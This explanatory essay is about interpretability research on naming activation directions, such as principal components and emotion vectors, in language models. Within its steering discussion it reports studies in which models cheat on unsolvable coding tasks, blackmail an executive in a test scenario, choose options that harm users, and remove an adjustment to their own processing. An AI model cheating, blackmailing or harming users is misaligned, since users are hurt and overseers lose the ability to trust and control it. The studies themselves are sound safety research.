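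Principal components pose another problem because each one is a difference between activations, while an NLA learns to describe whole activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested NLAs for four open models on combinations such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the best position, the descriptions included the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never included the subtracted word.

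These combinations still resemble a whole activation, because adding two and subtracting one leaves whatever all activations share. A pure difference lacks this shared part. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested pure differences, by subtracting a model's activations from those of copies trained to hide a secret word. Descriptions of these differences revealed the word for most copies. To name a principal component, it might be safer to start from the average activation, move the same distance towards each pole, and compare the two descriptions.

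*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to describe an SAE direction from the vector alone, with no example texts. This avoids misleading examples, but the model might do worse on principal components because it was trained on SAE directions.

Some researchers also suspect that such tools only reconstruct the input text and describe it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this by rebuilding the text from the activation and having a model answer questions from the result. This did as well as the direct method on half of one set of tasks. But *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran the same text through three copies of a model that hid different words, and got three different answers. The dispute matters less for naming a component, because researchers want to know how the texts at its two ends differ.

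### Naming axes of style automatically

Mallavarapu and Gu automated the whole process from PCA to names, then compared the names with what people wanted. They used 20 writing prompts, such as describing a busy night market or congratulating a team on a launch. For each prompt, they took four steps:

1. They sampled 30 answers from the same model.
2. They averaged each answer's activations in the second-to-last layer, ran PCA on the 30 averages, and kept two components.
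3. They steered the model towards each end of each component, with $\alpha=\pm0.6$, to produce a pair of contrasting texts.
4. They showed each pair to another model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and told it to name the most prominent difference in style in exactly one word.

For the message about the launch, one axis was named "Formality". The text at one end began "Hey Team!" and the text at the other began "Greetings esteemed colleagues".

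Separately, eight people listed up to five style controls they would like for each prompt. Mallavarapu and Gu counted a name as a match if its embedding, a vector from a small text model, had a cosine similarity of at least 0.65 with the embedding of a control someone had listed. With activations from Qwen3.5-4B, an average of 72.8% of the names matched over nine runs. When they ran PCA on embeddings of the answers instead of activations, 38.4% matched. With activations from DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35.3% matched, apparently because its leading components mostly reflected format and structure.

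The threshold of 0.65 is not absurd. It lets "Snarkiness" count as a match for "Sarcasm", for example, since their cosine is about 0.68. But the results depend heavily on it, as Mallavarapu and Gu show for a single run with 40 names:

| Minimum cosine | Names that matched | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 32 | 80.0% |
| 0.65 | 25 | 62.5% |
| 0.70 | 22 | 55.0% |
| 0.85 | 14 | 35.0% |
| 1.00 (same word) | 10 | 25.0% |

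The share falls smoothly, so no threshold is clearly the right one. This run was below average, since the nine runs together reached 72.8% at the same threshold. The comparison with text embeddings and DeepSeek is fairer because all three figures use a threshold of 0.65, but the study doesn't show how large the gaps would be at other thresholds.

We also don't know how many matches guessing would produce. Each person asked for about four traits per prompt, so a name had around 30 chances to match, and a judge that always answered "Formality" might have done quite well. The axes from text embeddings mostly reflected superficial properties such as answer length, yet 38.4% of their names matched. This may be because the judge tended to choose popular words. That tendency could also inflate the study's estimate of an 82.5% chance of finding an axis again in another run, because the study compared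 the axes' names rather than their directions.

Finally, the eight people read the contrasting texts and rated the names. They called the name mostly or highly accurate in 75.6% of 320 ratings. They did not rate any deliberately wrong names for comparison, so a vague name that suits many pairs of texts could also have scored well.

The study's best evidence is that Qwen's names matched twice as often as DeepSeek's. Both models had the same prompts, judge and threshold, so popular words alone are unlikely to explain the difference. Qwen's leading components seem to capture style, even if 72.8% overstates how often the names are right.

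### Why a plausible name is weak evidence

The judge in that study had to answer with one word and could not say that there was no clear difference. People also find patterns readily. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took the ten sentences with the highest projections on each of various directions in BERT, and two annotators looked for a pattern in each set. Both found one for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions, compared with 14% of sets of ten random sentences.

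The patterns were real, but they were not evidence of a concept, because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The most extreme sentences in any direction therefore tend to have activations close together and to share something. The patterns also changed with the collection of text. For one neuron, the top sentences in a set of questions from the website Quora were about the meanings of songs, while those in a set from Wikipedia were about events on particular dates. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections.

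Random directions also have some meaning, because each is a mixture of the principal components. A component with 20% of the total variance accounts, on average, for roughly 20% of the variance along a random direction. A reader may correctly notice that component's effect and give the random direction the component's name.

High automatic scores can also come from patterns in the text, without any learning by the model. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In the larger models, descriptions of the features scored about as well as those from trained models. The features in the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, which made them easy to describe and predict. When the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance.

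Searching through many components causes further false matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, several principal components correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% significance level, but none of these correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Comparing 100 components with 20 possible names requires 2,000 tests, which should produce about 100 false matches at the 5% level.

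### Controls for false names

The simplest control is to put random directions through the same naming process. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) did this with 150 features per method, and its learned directions scored far higher than random ones. Practically every direction will get a name, so researchers should compare how well the names predict new projections. They should also test random mixtures of the leading components. If the mixtures' names predict as well as the components' names, the names describe the space but give no reason to prefer the components as its axes.

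Researchers can also run the same texts through an untrained copy of the model, as in the earlier comparison of variances. If the same name predicts projections onto an axis in that copy equally well, it is little evidence of what the trained model learned. Testing the name on a second corpus, preferably by different kinds of writers, shows whether it fits only the first collection. Researchers have to keep the name fixed during this test, or they will be finding another pattern instead of testing the first.

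Raters should not know which directions are random, and they should read the texts before seeing any proposed name. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one expert usually read the suggested names first and later had to reverse three judgements. The two who started with the texts did not have to reverse any. Three people are too few to prove much, but reading the texts first takes no extra work.

Raters also need the option to answer "no name". The annotators for *ICA Lens* marked 8 of 150 components as unclear. It would help to know how often they would have marked random directions as unclear, because the option does little to prevent meaningless names if raters hardly ever use it.

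### One axis, two names

The following example is invented. Suppose that the sixth component of a corpus of 50,000 personal accounts has these passages near its ends:

- **Positive pole:** a man waits for a biopsy result; a mother listens for her son's car at two in the morning; a student keeps reloading a page of exam grades.
- **Negative pole:** a widow gives away her husband's coats; a couple eat dinner in their new flat; a retired runner describes a race she lost in 1988.

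A language model proposes the name "anxious or calm". A human reader suggests "outcome still open or already settled". Both names fit all six passages. The words that the positive pole promotes include "nervous" and "whether", so they support both names. In 200 random pairs of unseen passages, predictions of which passage has the higher projection are right 62% of the time using the first name and 66% using the second, a difference too small to decide between them. Steering towards the positive pole makes characters worry, but it also delays the news they are waiting for.

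The researchers need texts that have one trait without the other. For example, a prisoner can be anxious even though the sentence is fixed and starts on Monday, and a gardener can be calm while wondering what some unlabelled seeds will grow into. The researchers write ten passages for each of the four combinations, with similar subjects, lengths and tenses. Raters who know nothing about the axis confirm that the passages have the intended traits. The rows of the table below should differ if the first name is right, and the columns should differ if the second is right. The numbers are average projections onto the axis, in standard deviations from the corpus average.

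| | Outcome open | Outcome settled |
|---|---|---|
| **Anxious** | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| **Calm** | 1.2 | −0.1 |

An open outcome raises the projection by 1.3 and anxiety raises it by only 0.4, so "open outcome" is a much better name for the direction than "anxiety". "Anxiety" did well earlier because people waiting for news are often anxious.

The axis could still reflect grammar, since accounts of open outcomes contain many words such as "whether", "if" and "yet". The researchers rewrite the 20 open passages without these words, so that "She did not know yet whether she had passed" becomes "The envelope lay on the table, still sealed." If the axis were tracking those words, the projections would fall to about zero, but in this example they hardly change.

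The name predicts projections equally well in a collection of interviews, and much better than the names that raters give to random directions. The researchers can now report that the axis partly measures whether an outcome is still open. By the formula above, being right on 66% of random pairs implies a correlation of about 0.48, so the name accounts for only roughly 23% of the variance along the axis.

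## Directions that no human name fits, and what they say about the model

Many real directions will be harder to name than the invented axis above, and some will have no useful name. Such a direction may be an artefact or a mixture of several things that have names. It may also track something familiar that has no single word, or something for which people have no concept. The last possibility is the most exciting, but the other three can easily be mistaken for it.

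### Why a name may be missing

**Artefacts** have no name because they don't correspond to anything the texts mean. The classifier that Sofroniew and colleagues trained to recognise hidden emotions was probably an artefact. Someone who saw only the passages from ordinary documents that scored highest on it might have concluded that the model groups texts in a way people can't understand. Researchers can test for an artefact by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as where the passages are cut, whether tokens with massive activations are included, or which corpus is used. If different kinds of text then appear at the two ends of the direction, it was probably an artefact.

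**Mixtures** are common. According to *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026), a single coordinate of a network's activations typically combines many interpretable features, and a principal component can do the same. At some layers of Claude, arousal was spread over PC2 and PC3. If arousal lay halfway between two components of equal variance, each would have a correlation of only 0.71 with it, and half the variance along each would come from something else. Neither component would have a good name, but rotating both axes by 45° would align one of them with arousal. Researchers can test for a mixture by looking for axes that are easier to name in the space that neighbouring components span, and by checking whether a few named traits together predict the projection onto a component.

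A direction may have no name because the language lacks a word for it. Sofroniew and colleagues found a direction for what they call "deflected emotion", as when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation where they would normally show anger. English has no everyday word for this, but a sentence can explain it. Other languages have words that English lacks, such as the Korean "jeong", which Hewitt and colleagues describe as an affection that develops only over time and can include hate. Researchers can test for a missing word by checking whether raters predict projections onto the direction better from a full description than from the best single word.

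**Missing concepts** are so far hypothetical in language models. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, call them xeno-representations and propose a way to search for them. Their imagined example is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Broken expectation" roughly covers all four, but the model might be using a more exact relation that nobody has thought of. A stable direction that affects the model's output would count as a missing concept if it still lacked a good description after researchers had ruled out the other three explanations.

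The closest real cases come from games. In 2016, AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game of Go against Lee Sedol, and Hewitt and colleagues say that people still don't understand the general idea behind it. The chess concepts from AlphaZero were also new to people, but grandmasters later learned them, so the lack of a human concept can be temporary.

### Why a missing concept needs an argument by elimination

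Pierucci and colleagues look for structure with three properties: researchers can find it repeatedly, changing it affects what the model does, and attempts to interpret it give weak or unstable results.

A mixture can have all three properties. Researchers might reliably locate the blend of grief and illness described earlier and steer the model with it, while one rater calls it "grief" and another "illness". Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that a representation with a clear causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation. No known test is positive only when humans lack the concept, and whether people find a name also depends on who tries and for how long.

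Researchers can at least estimate how much remains to be explained. They could have people paraphrase every passage, and measure the correlation $\rho$ between the projections of the originals and the paraphrases. Roughly a share $\rho$ of the variance then comes from whatever the paraphrases preserve, which is mostly meaning. If all the proposed names together account for a share $R^2$ on new texts, the unexplained part is about

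$$\rho-R^2 .$$

If $\rho$ is 0.85 and $R^2$ is 0.80, little is left to name. If $\rho$ is the same but $R^2$ is only 0.35, half of the variance along the axis reflects something that survives paraphrase and that nobody has described. That half could still be made up of many small, ordinary effects.

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that a model has more possible distinctions than language can describe. They treat any set of internal states as a property. If there are infinitely many states, there are uncountably many such sets but only countably many finite descriptions, so some sets have no description. This is correct, but nearly all of those sets are arbitrary, and Pierucci and colleagues agree that only experiments can show which distinctions a model uses. The argument also has little bearing on principal components, because a direction in 4,096 dimensions takes up about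 8 kilobytes, and "texts with a projection above 2" is a finite description of one end. A direction may still lack a short description that people can understand, but we cannot find out by counting whether one exists.

The published evidence doesn't show how often models have concepts without a human counterpart. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that researchers keep finding familiar concepts partly because their methods start from human labels, or because they judge the results by whether people can name them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the search for concepts without a human counterpart as underexplored. But models learn mostly from human writing, so they may have mostly human concepts. The leading components of text about human experience seem especially unlikely to reveal any other kind, because they reflect differences that appear across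 much human writing, and people have probably noticed most of those.

### A named axis need not be a cause

Giving a direction a good name creates a different risk, because the name can suggest a single underlying cause where there is none. Psychologists have debated this problem for more than a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a single general ability was responsible. Factor analysis grew out of this work. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson pointed out that the same pattern can arise without any general ability.

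Suppose that the mind has $N$ small, independent abilities, each with a variance of 1, and that a score on test $i$ is the sum of a random share $p_i$ of them. Two tests then have about $Np_ip_j$ abilities in common, so their correlation is

$$\frac{Np_ip_j}{\sqrt{Np_i}\,\sqrt{Np_j}}=\sqrt{p_i}\,\sqrt{p_j}.$$

A single general factor whose correlation with each test $i$ is $\sqrt{p_i}$ would produce the same correlations between tests. If ten tests each draw on half of the abilities, all the correlations are 0.5 and PC1 accounts for 55% of the variance. In this example PC1 only summarizes the overlap between tests, though it would be natural to name it "intelligence". Treating such a summary as the cause of the correlations is called reification. Thomson's argument shows only that we can't tell from the correlations whether general intelligence is real.

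A valence component could arise in the same way. Pleasant accounts contain more reunions and promotions, and unpleasant ones contain more illness and debt. Even if a model had hundreds of separate features for such things and no overall measure of pleasantness, PCA could still return an axis from pleasant to unpleasant.

Steering along the component also doesn't show whether the model uses overall pleasantness or the separate features, because it changes all of those features at once. A better test would compare two changes that move the activation equally far along the component, one derived from texts about health and the other from texts about praise. If the model uses overall pleasantness, both should have about the same effect on an unrelated judgement, such as whether a stranger will be kind. Very different effects would suggest that it uses the separate features.

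Peiris sees a similar problem in the steering results for Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model coding tasks that it could not solve honestly. Increasing the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1 times the average length of an activation raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. The same change in "calm" lowered it from about 65% to about 10%. When they added "desperate", the model could cheat without showing emotion, whereas subtracting "calm" produced outbursts in capital letters. Peiris argues that if desperation were the cause, the model should have sounded desperate, but this isn't decisive, because desperate people can also cheat without sounding desperate.

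A finding from Claude Mythos Preview supports Peiris better. Vectors for paranoia (an emotion) and perfectionism (a personality trait) both made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. A single variable that both vectors partly capture, such as caution, would explain this more simply than two separate causes.

Valence may also matter less to behaviour than its rank among the components suggests. In one version of the blackmail test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed an executive in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72%, and steering towards "calm" lowered it to 0%. But steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that valence alone does not drive it.

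*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) argues that a feature deserves a human concept's name only if it also plays a similar role in the model's computation. *The Pain Axis* (2026) describes a direction whose name fits only some of its effects. Steering along this direction makes models write about distress, as the name suggests, but it also makes larger models choose options that harm the user far more often than steering along a random direction of the same length does. The paper attributes these choices more to a breakdown in avoiding harm than to the attempt to escape pain that the name would suggest.

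### What to call an unnamed direction

There are at least four ways to refer to a direction without a good name. The table applies them to the invented axis.

| Method | Example | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest human word | "Anxiety" | Everyone understands it | It implies things that nobody has tested |
| Invented word | "Tavel" | It has no misleading associations | It means nothing until someone explains it |
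| Functional description | "Higher when an outcome is still open" | It makes a prediction | It is long and may cover little of the variance |
| Number with stored examples | "Layer 20, component 6", with 40 passages | It identifies the direction exactly | It explains nothing |

Some writers make a sensible case for ordinary words. In *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, an essay in the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, Nicole Rust compares "emotion" with "memory". People say that a laptop has memory without thinking that it remembers as they do. Rust thinks that a different word for Claude's "emotions" would prevent confusion, but that good alternatives are hard to find. The comparison is helpful, although many people wonder whether chatbots have an inner life, which hardly anyone wonders about laptops.

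Critics of human labels often replace them with other human labels. *The Anthropic Problem* rejects "desperation" as a label for the pattern in Claude and says "trauma response" is closer, but that label implies at least as much about the model.

A 2026 proposal would give emotion vectors "AI-native" names wherever they do something without a clear human parallel. "Desperate" would become "protenus", from the Latin for moving forward, when the model pursues a goal under tight constraints. "Calm" would become "inhibitor" where it prevents extreme behaviour. The proposal's main argument is that desperation makes people reason badly, while the steered model can remain efficient. But when Sofroniew and colleagues added the "desperate" vector in the blackmail test, they described the model's reasoning as increasingly frantic. The new names also imply theories about what the vectors do, so if Peiris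 is right that the "desperate" vector tracks a lack of options, "protenus" is as misleading as the original name.

Hewitt and colleagues make a better case for invented words. Calling a direction "sentiment" encourages people to assume that it matches the human idea, and a new label reminds them that it may not. Short words are also easier to combine than descriptions, as in "houseboat".

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested invented words on Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a new word to the model's vocabulary and trained only that word's vector, using 2,100 examples of answers with a chosen trait, such as flattery or brevity. They then asked the model what the word meant and replaced the word in the prompt with that answer, to see whether it produced the same behaviour. The table shows how much of the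 gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples each version closed, averaged over seven traits.

| What the prompt contained | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| The invented word | 92% |
| The model's long description of it | 83% |
| The best single synonym the model offered | 39% |
| The first synonym the model offered | 25% |

A description in ordinary language worked nearly as well as the new word and much better than a single existing word. This supports using functional descriptions, although the researchers chose traits that people can already describe. One could try the method on a principal component by steering a model along it, training a new word on the resulting texts, and testing the model's description of that word.

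The experiments also show that a strange label can refer to an ordinary concept. Gemma had learned an invented word from one-sentence answers, and it gave "lack" as a synonym. Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model that had never been exposed to the invented word, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym. The concept here was brevity, though someone who knew only the word "lack" might have suspected a concept that people don't have.

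The safest practice is to identify each direction by a permanent number, attach a functional description with its measured accuracy, and treat any one-word name as informal. Numbers also distinguish directions that would otherwise share a name. In Claude, the directions for the current speaker's emotion and for the other speaker's version of the same emotion are nearly at right angles. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the valence directions at different layers of Apertus-8B never had a cosine above 0.49 in absolute value when the model processed its own stories. That may partly be noise, but calling them all "valence" would hide the possibility that they differ.

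### From human texts to states of the model

Even a well-tested axis describes how a model represents texts about experience. It doesn't follow that the model itself has a state that varies along the axis.

Unlabelled text still reflects a human point of view because people wrote it. The largest direction of variation might run from hopeful to hopeless accounts because writers care about that difference, whatever the model's own situation is.

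Representing an emotion is also different from having one. A novelist can keep track of a drowning man's panic without feeling it, and a model needs to do something similar to predict the next sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their vectors mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text. They wrote 16 scenarios in which two people felt different emotions, then referred back to each person. The vector for that person's emotion rose again in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low.

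Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" left the emotion directions almost the same, so this test found no special directions for the assistant. The vectors also don't always match what the speaker feels. In one version of the painkiller test, the user reported feeling great, but the activation of the "terrified" vector still rose with the dose, which fits the danger better than the user's mood. The model could still have a lasting emotional state that these methods miss. For example, it might use attention to look up earlier emotions when they are relevant.

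The model's representations of the assistant's emotions can still change what the assistant does. Anthropic compares the model to an actor whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. The assistant also writes code and sends emails, so its behavior has real consequences.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested how steering affects preferences by asking Claude to choose between pairs of 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, then steered the model while it read the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had an even chance of being chosen over another would now be chosen about 77%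 of the time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well each vector had tracked preferences beforehand. General disruption from steering would not explain this correlation.

These effects are large, but the steering was also strong, at half the average length of an activation. It also applied to the words describing an activity, so it may have made the activity look attractive without improving the model's mood.

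In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) provide a way to tell these apart. They had models write about their "present experience" in two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. The models then processed the finished text again, with a valence vector added only during the parts about one zone. With the steering switched off, the models chose which zone to continue in. The text was the same in every condition, and only the stored results of processing it differed. In five of seven open models, positive steering clearly shifted the choice towards the steered zone, and negative steering clearly shifted it away.

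Steering changed the model's own choice by about the same amount whether the text described the model's visits or those of someone called Maya, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in three models. It also changed predictions about Sam, who had never visited either zone. The steering therefore seems mainly to give the place a value that applies to anyone, rather than to make the model act on a memory of its own mood.

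Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way. They gave OLMo-2-32B, an open model, a tool that removed an unexplained "adjustment" to its processing. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under the strongest negative steering, compared with about 7% under random steering and 4% to 5% under positive steering. This looks more like a response to the model's own condition, but the model may also have been responding to the text it had written under negative steering, which it could read.

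Whether a direction distinguishes harm to the model from harm to others can depend on the layer, so a study of a single layer could reach either conclusion. *The Pain Axis* reports that its direction responds to harm aimed at the model but not to suffering it observes in the user. But *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-32B, harm aimed at the assistant had a higher projection than the same harm aimed at a coworker or the user in only 15 of 64 layers, mostly early ones. At the middle layer, the assistant and the coworker were practically tied, at 3.61 and 3.60 standard deviations. At the last layer, harm to others had the higher projection in every model.

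### What the model's own conversations would add

Sofroniew and colleagues built their vectors from stories, which they suggest may partly explain why they found no directions specific to the assistant. They also measured the vectors' activation on transcripts from more than 6,000 test scenarios in which Claude acted as the assistant. Activation of the "surprised" vector rose when a user mentioned an attachment that wasn't there, and activation of the "desperate" vector rose when the model noticed that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. Human accounts such as diaries contain little about running out of tokens, so PCA on them would give such situations almost no weight.

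Researchers could analyse these transcripts without labels by running PCA on activations from the assistant's turns alone, then measuring how much of the variance in the human corpus each component explains. A component that explains much of the variance in the assistant's turns but very little in the human corpus might reflect something specific to the assistant's situation. It might also just separate code from conversation, so it would need the same tests as any other component.

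Without steering, a transformer computes the same activations for the same sequence of tokens whether it wrote them or someone pasted them in, so these recordings would not reveal processing that the model uses only for its own words. The conversations do add different situations and the role of the assistant. Researchers could isolate the role by putting the same passage in the assistant's turn and in the user's turn. A direction that responds only in the assistant's turn would be better evidence of a state specific to the assistant than any direction found in diaries, although it could still be part of how the model represents a character.

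PCA would also miss any state that never changes, because centring would remove a mood present equally in every conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude with its base model and found a shift that might be partly constant in this way. Training Claude to be an assistant had increased the activation of vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" and decreased that of "playful" and "exuberant". The changes on neutral prompts had a correlation of 0.90 with those on emotionally challenging prompts. To find a constant shift without emotion labels, researchers would have to run both models on the same conversations and compare their average activations.
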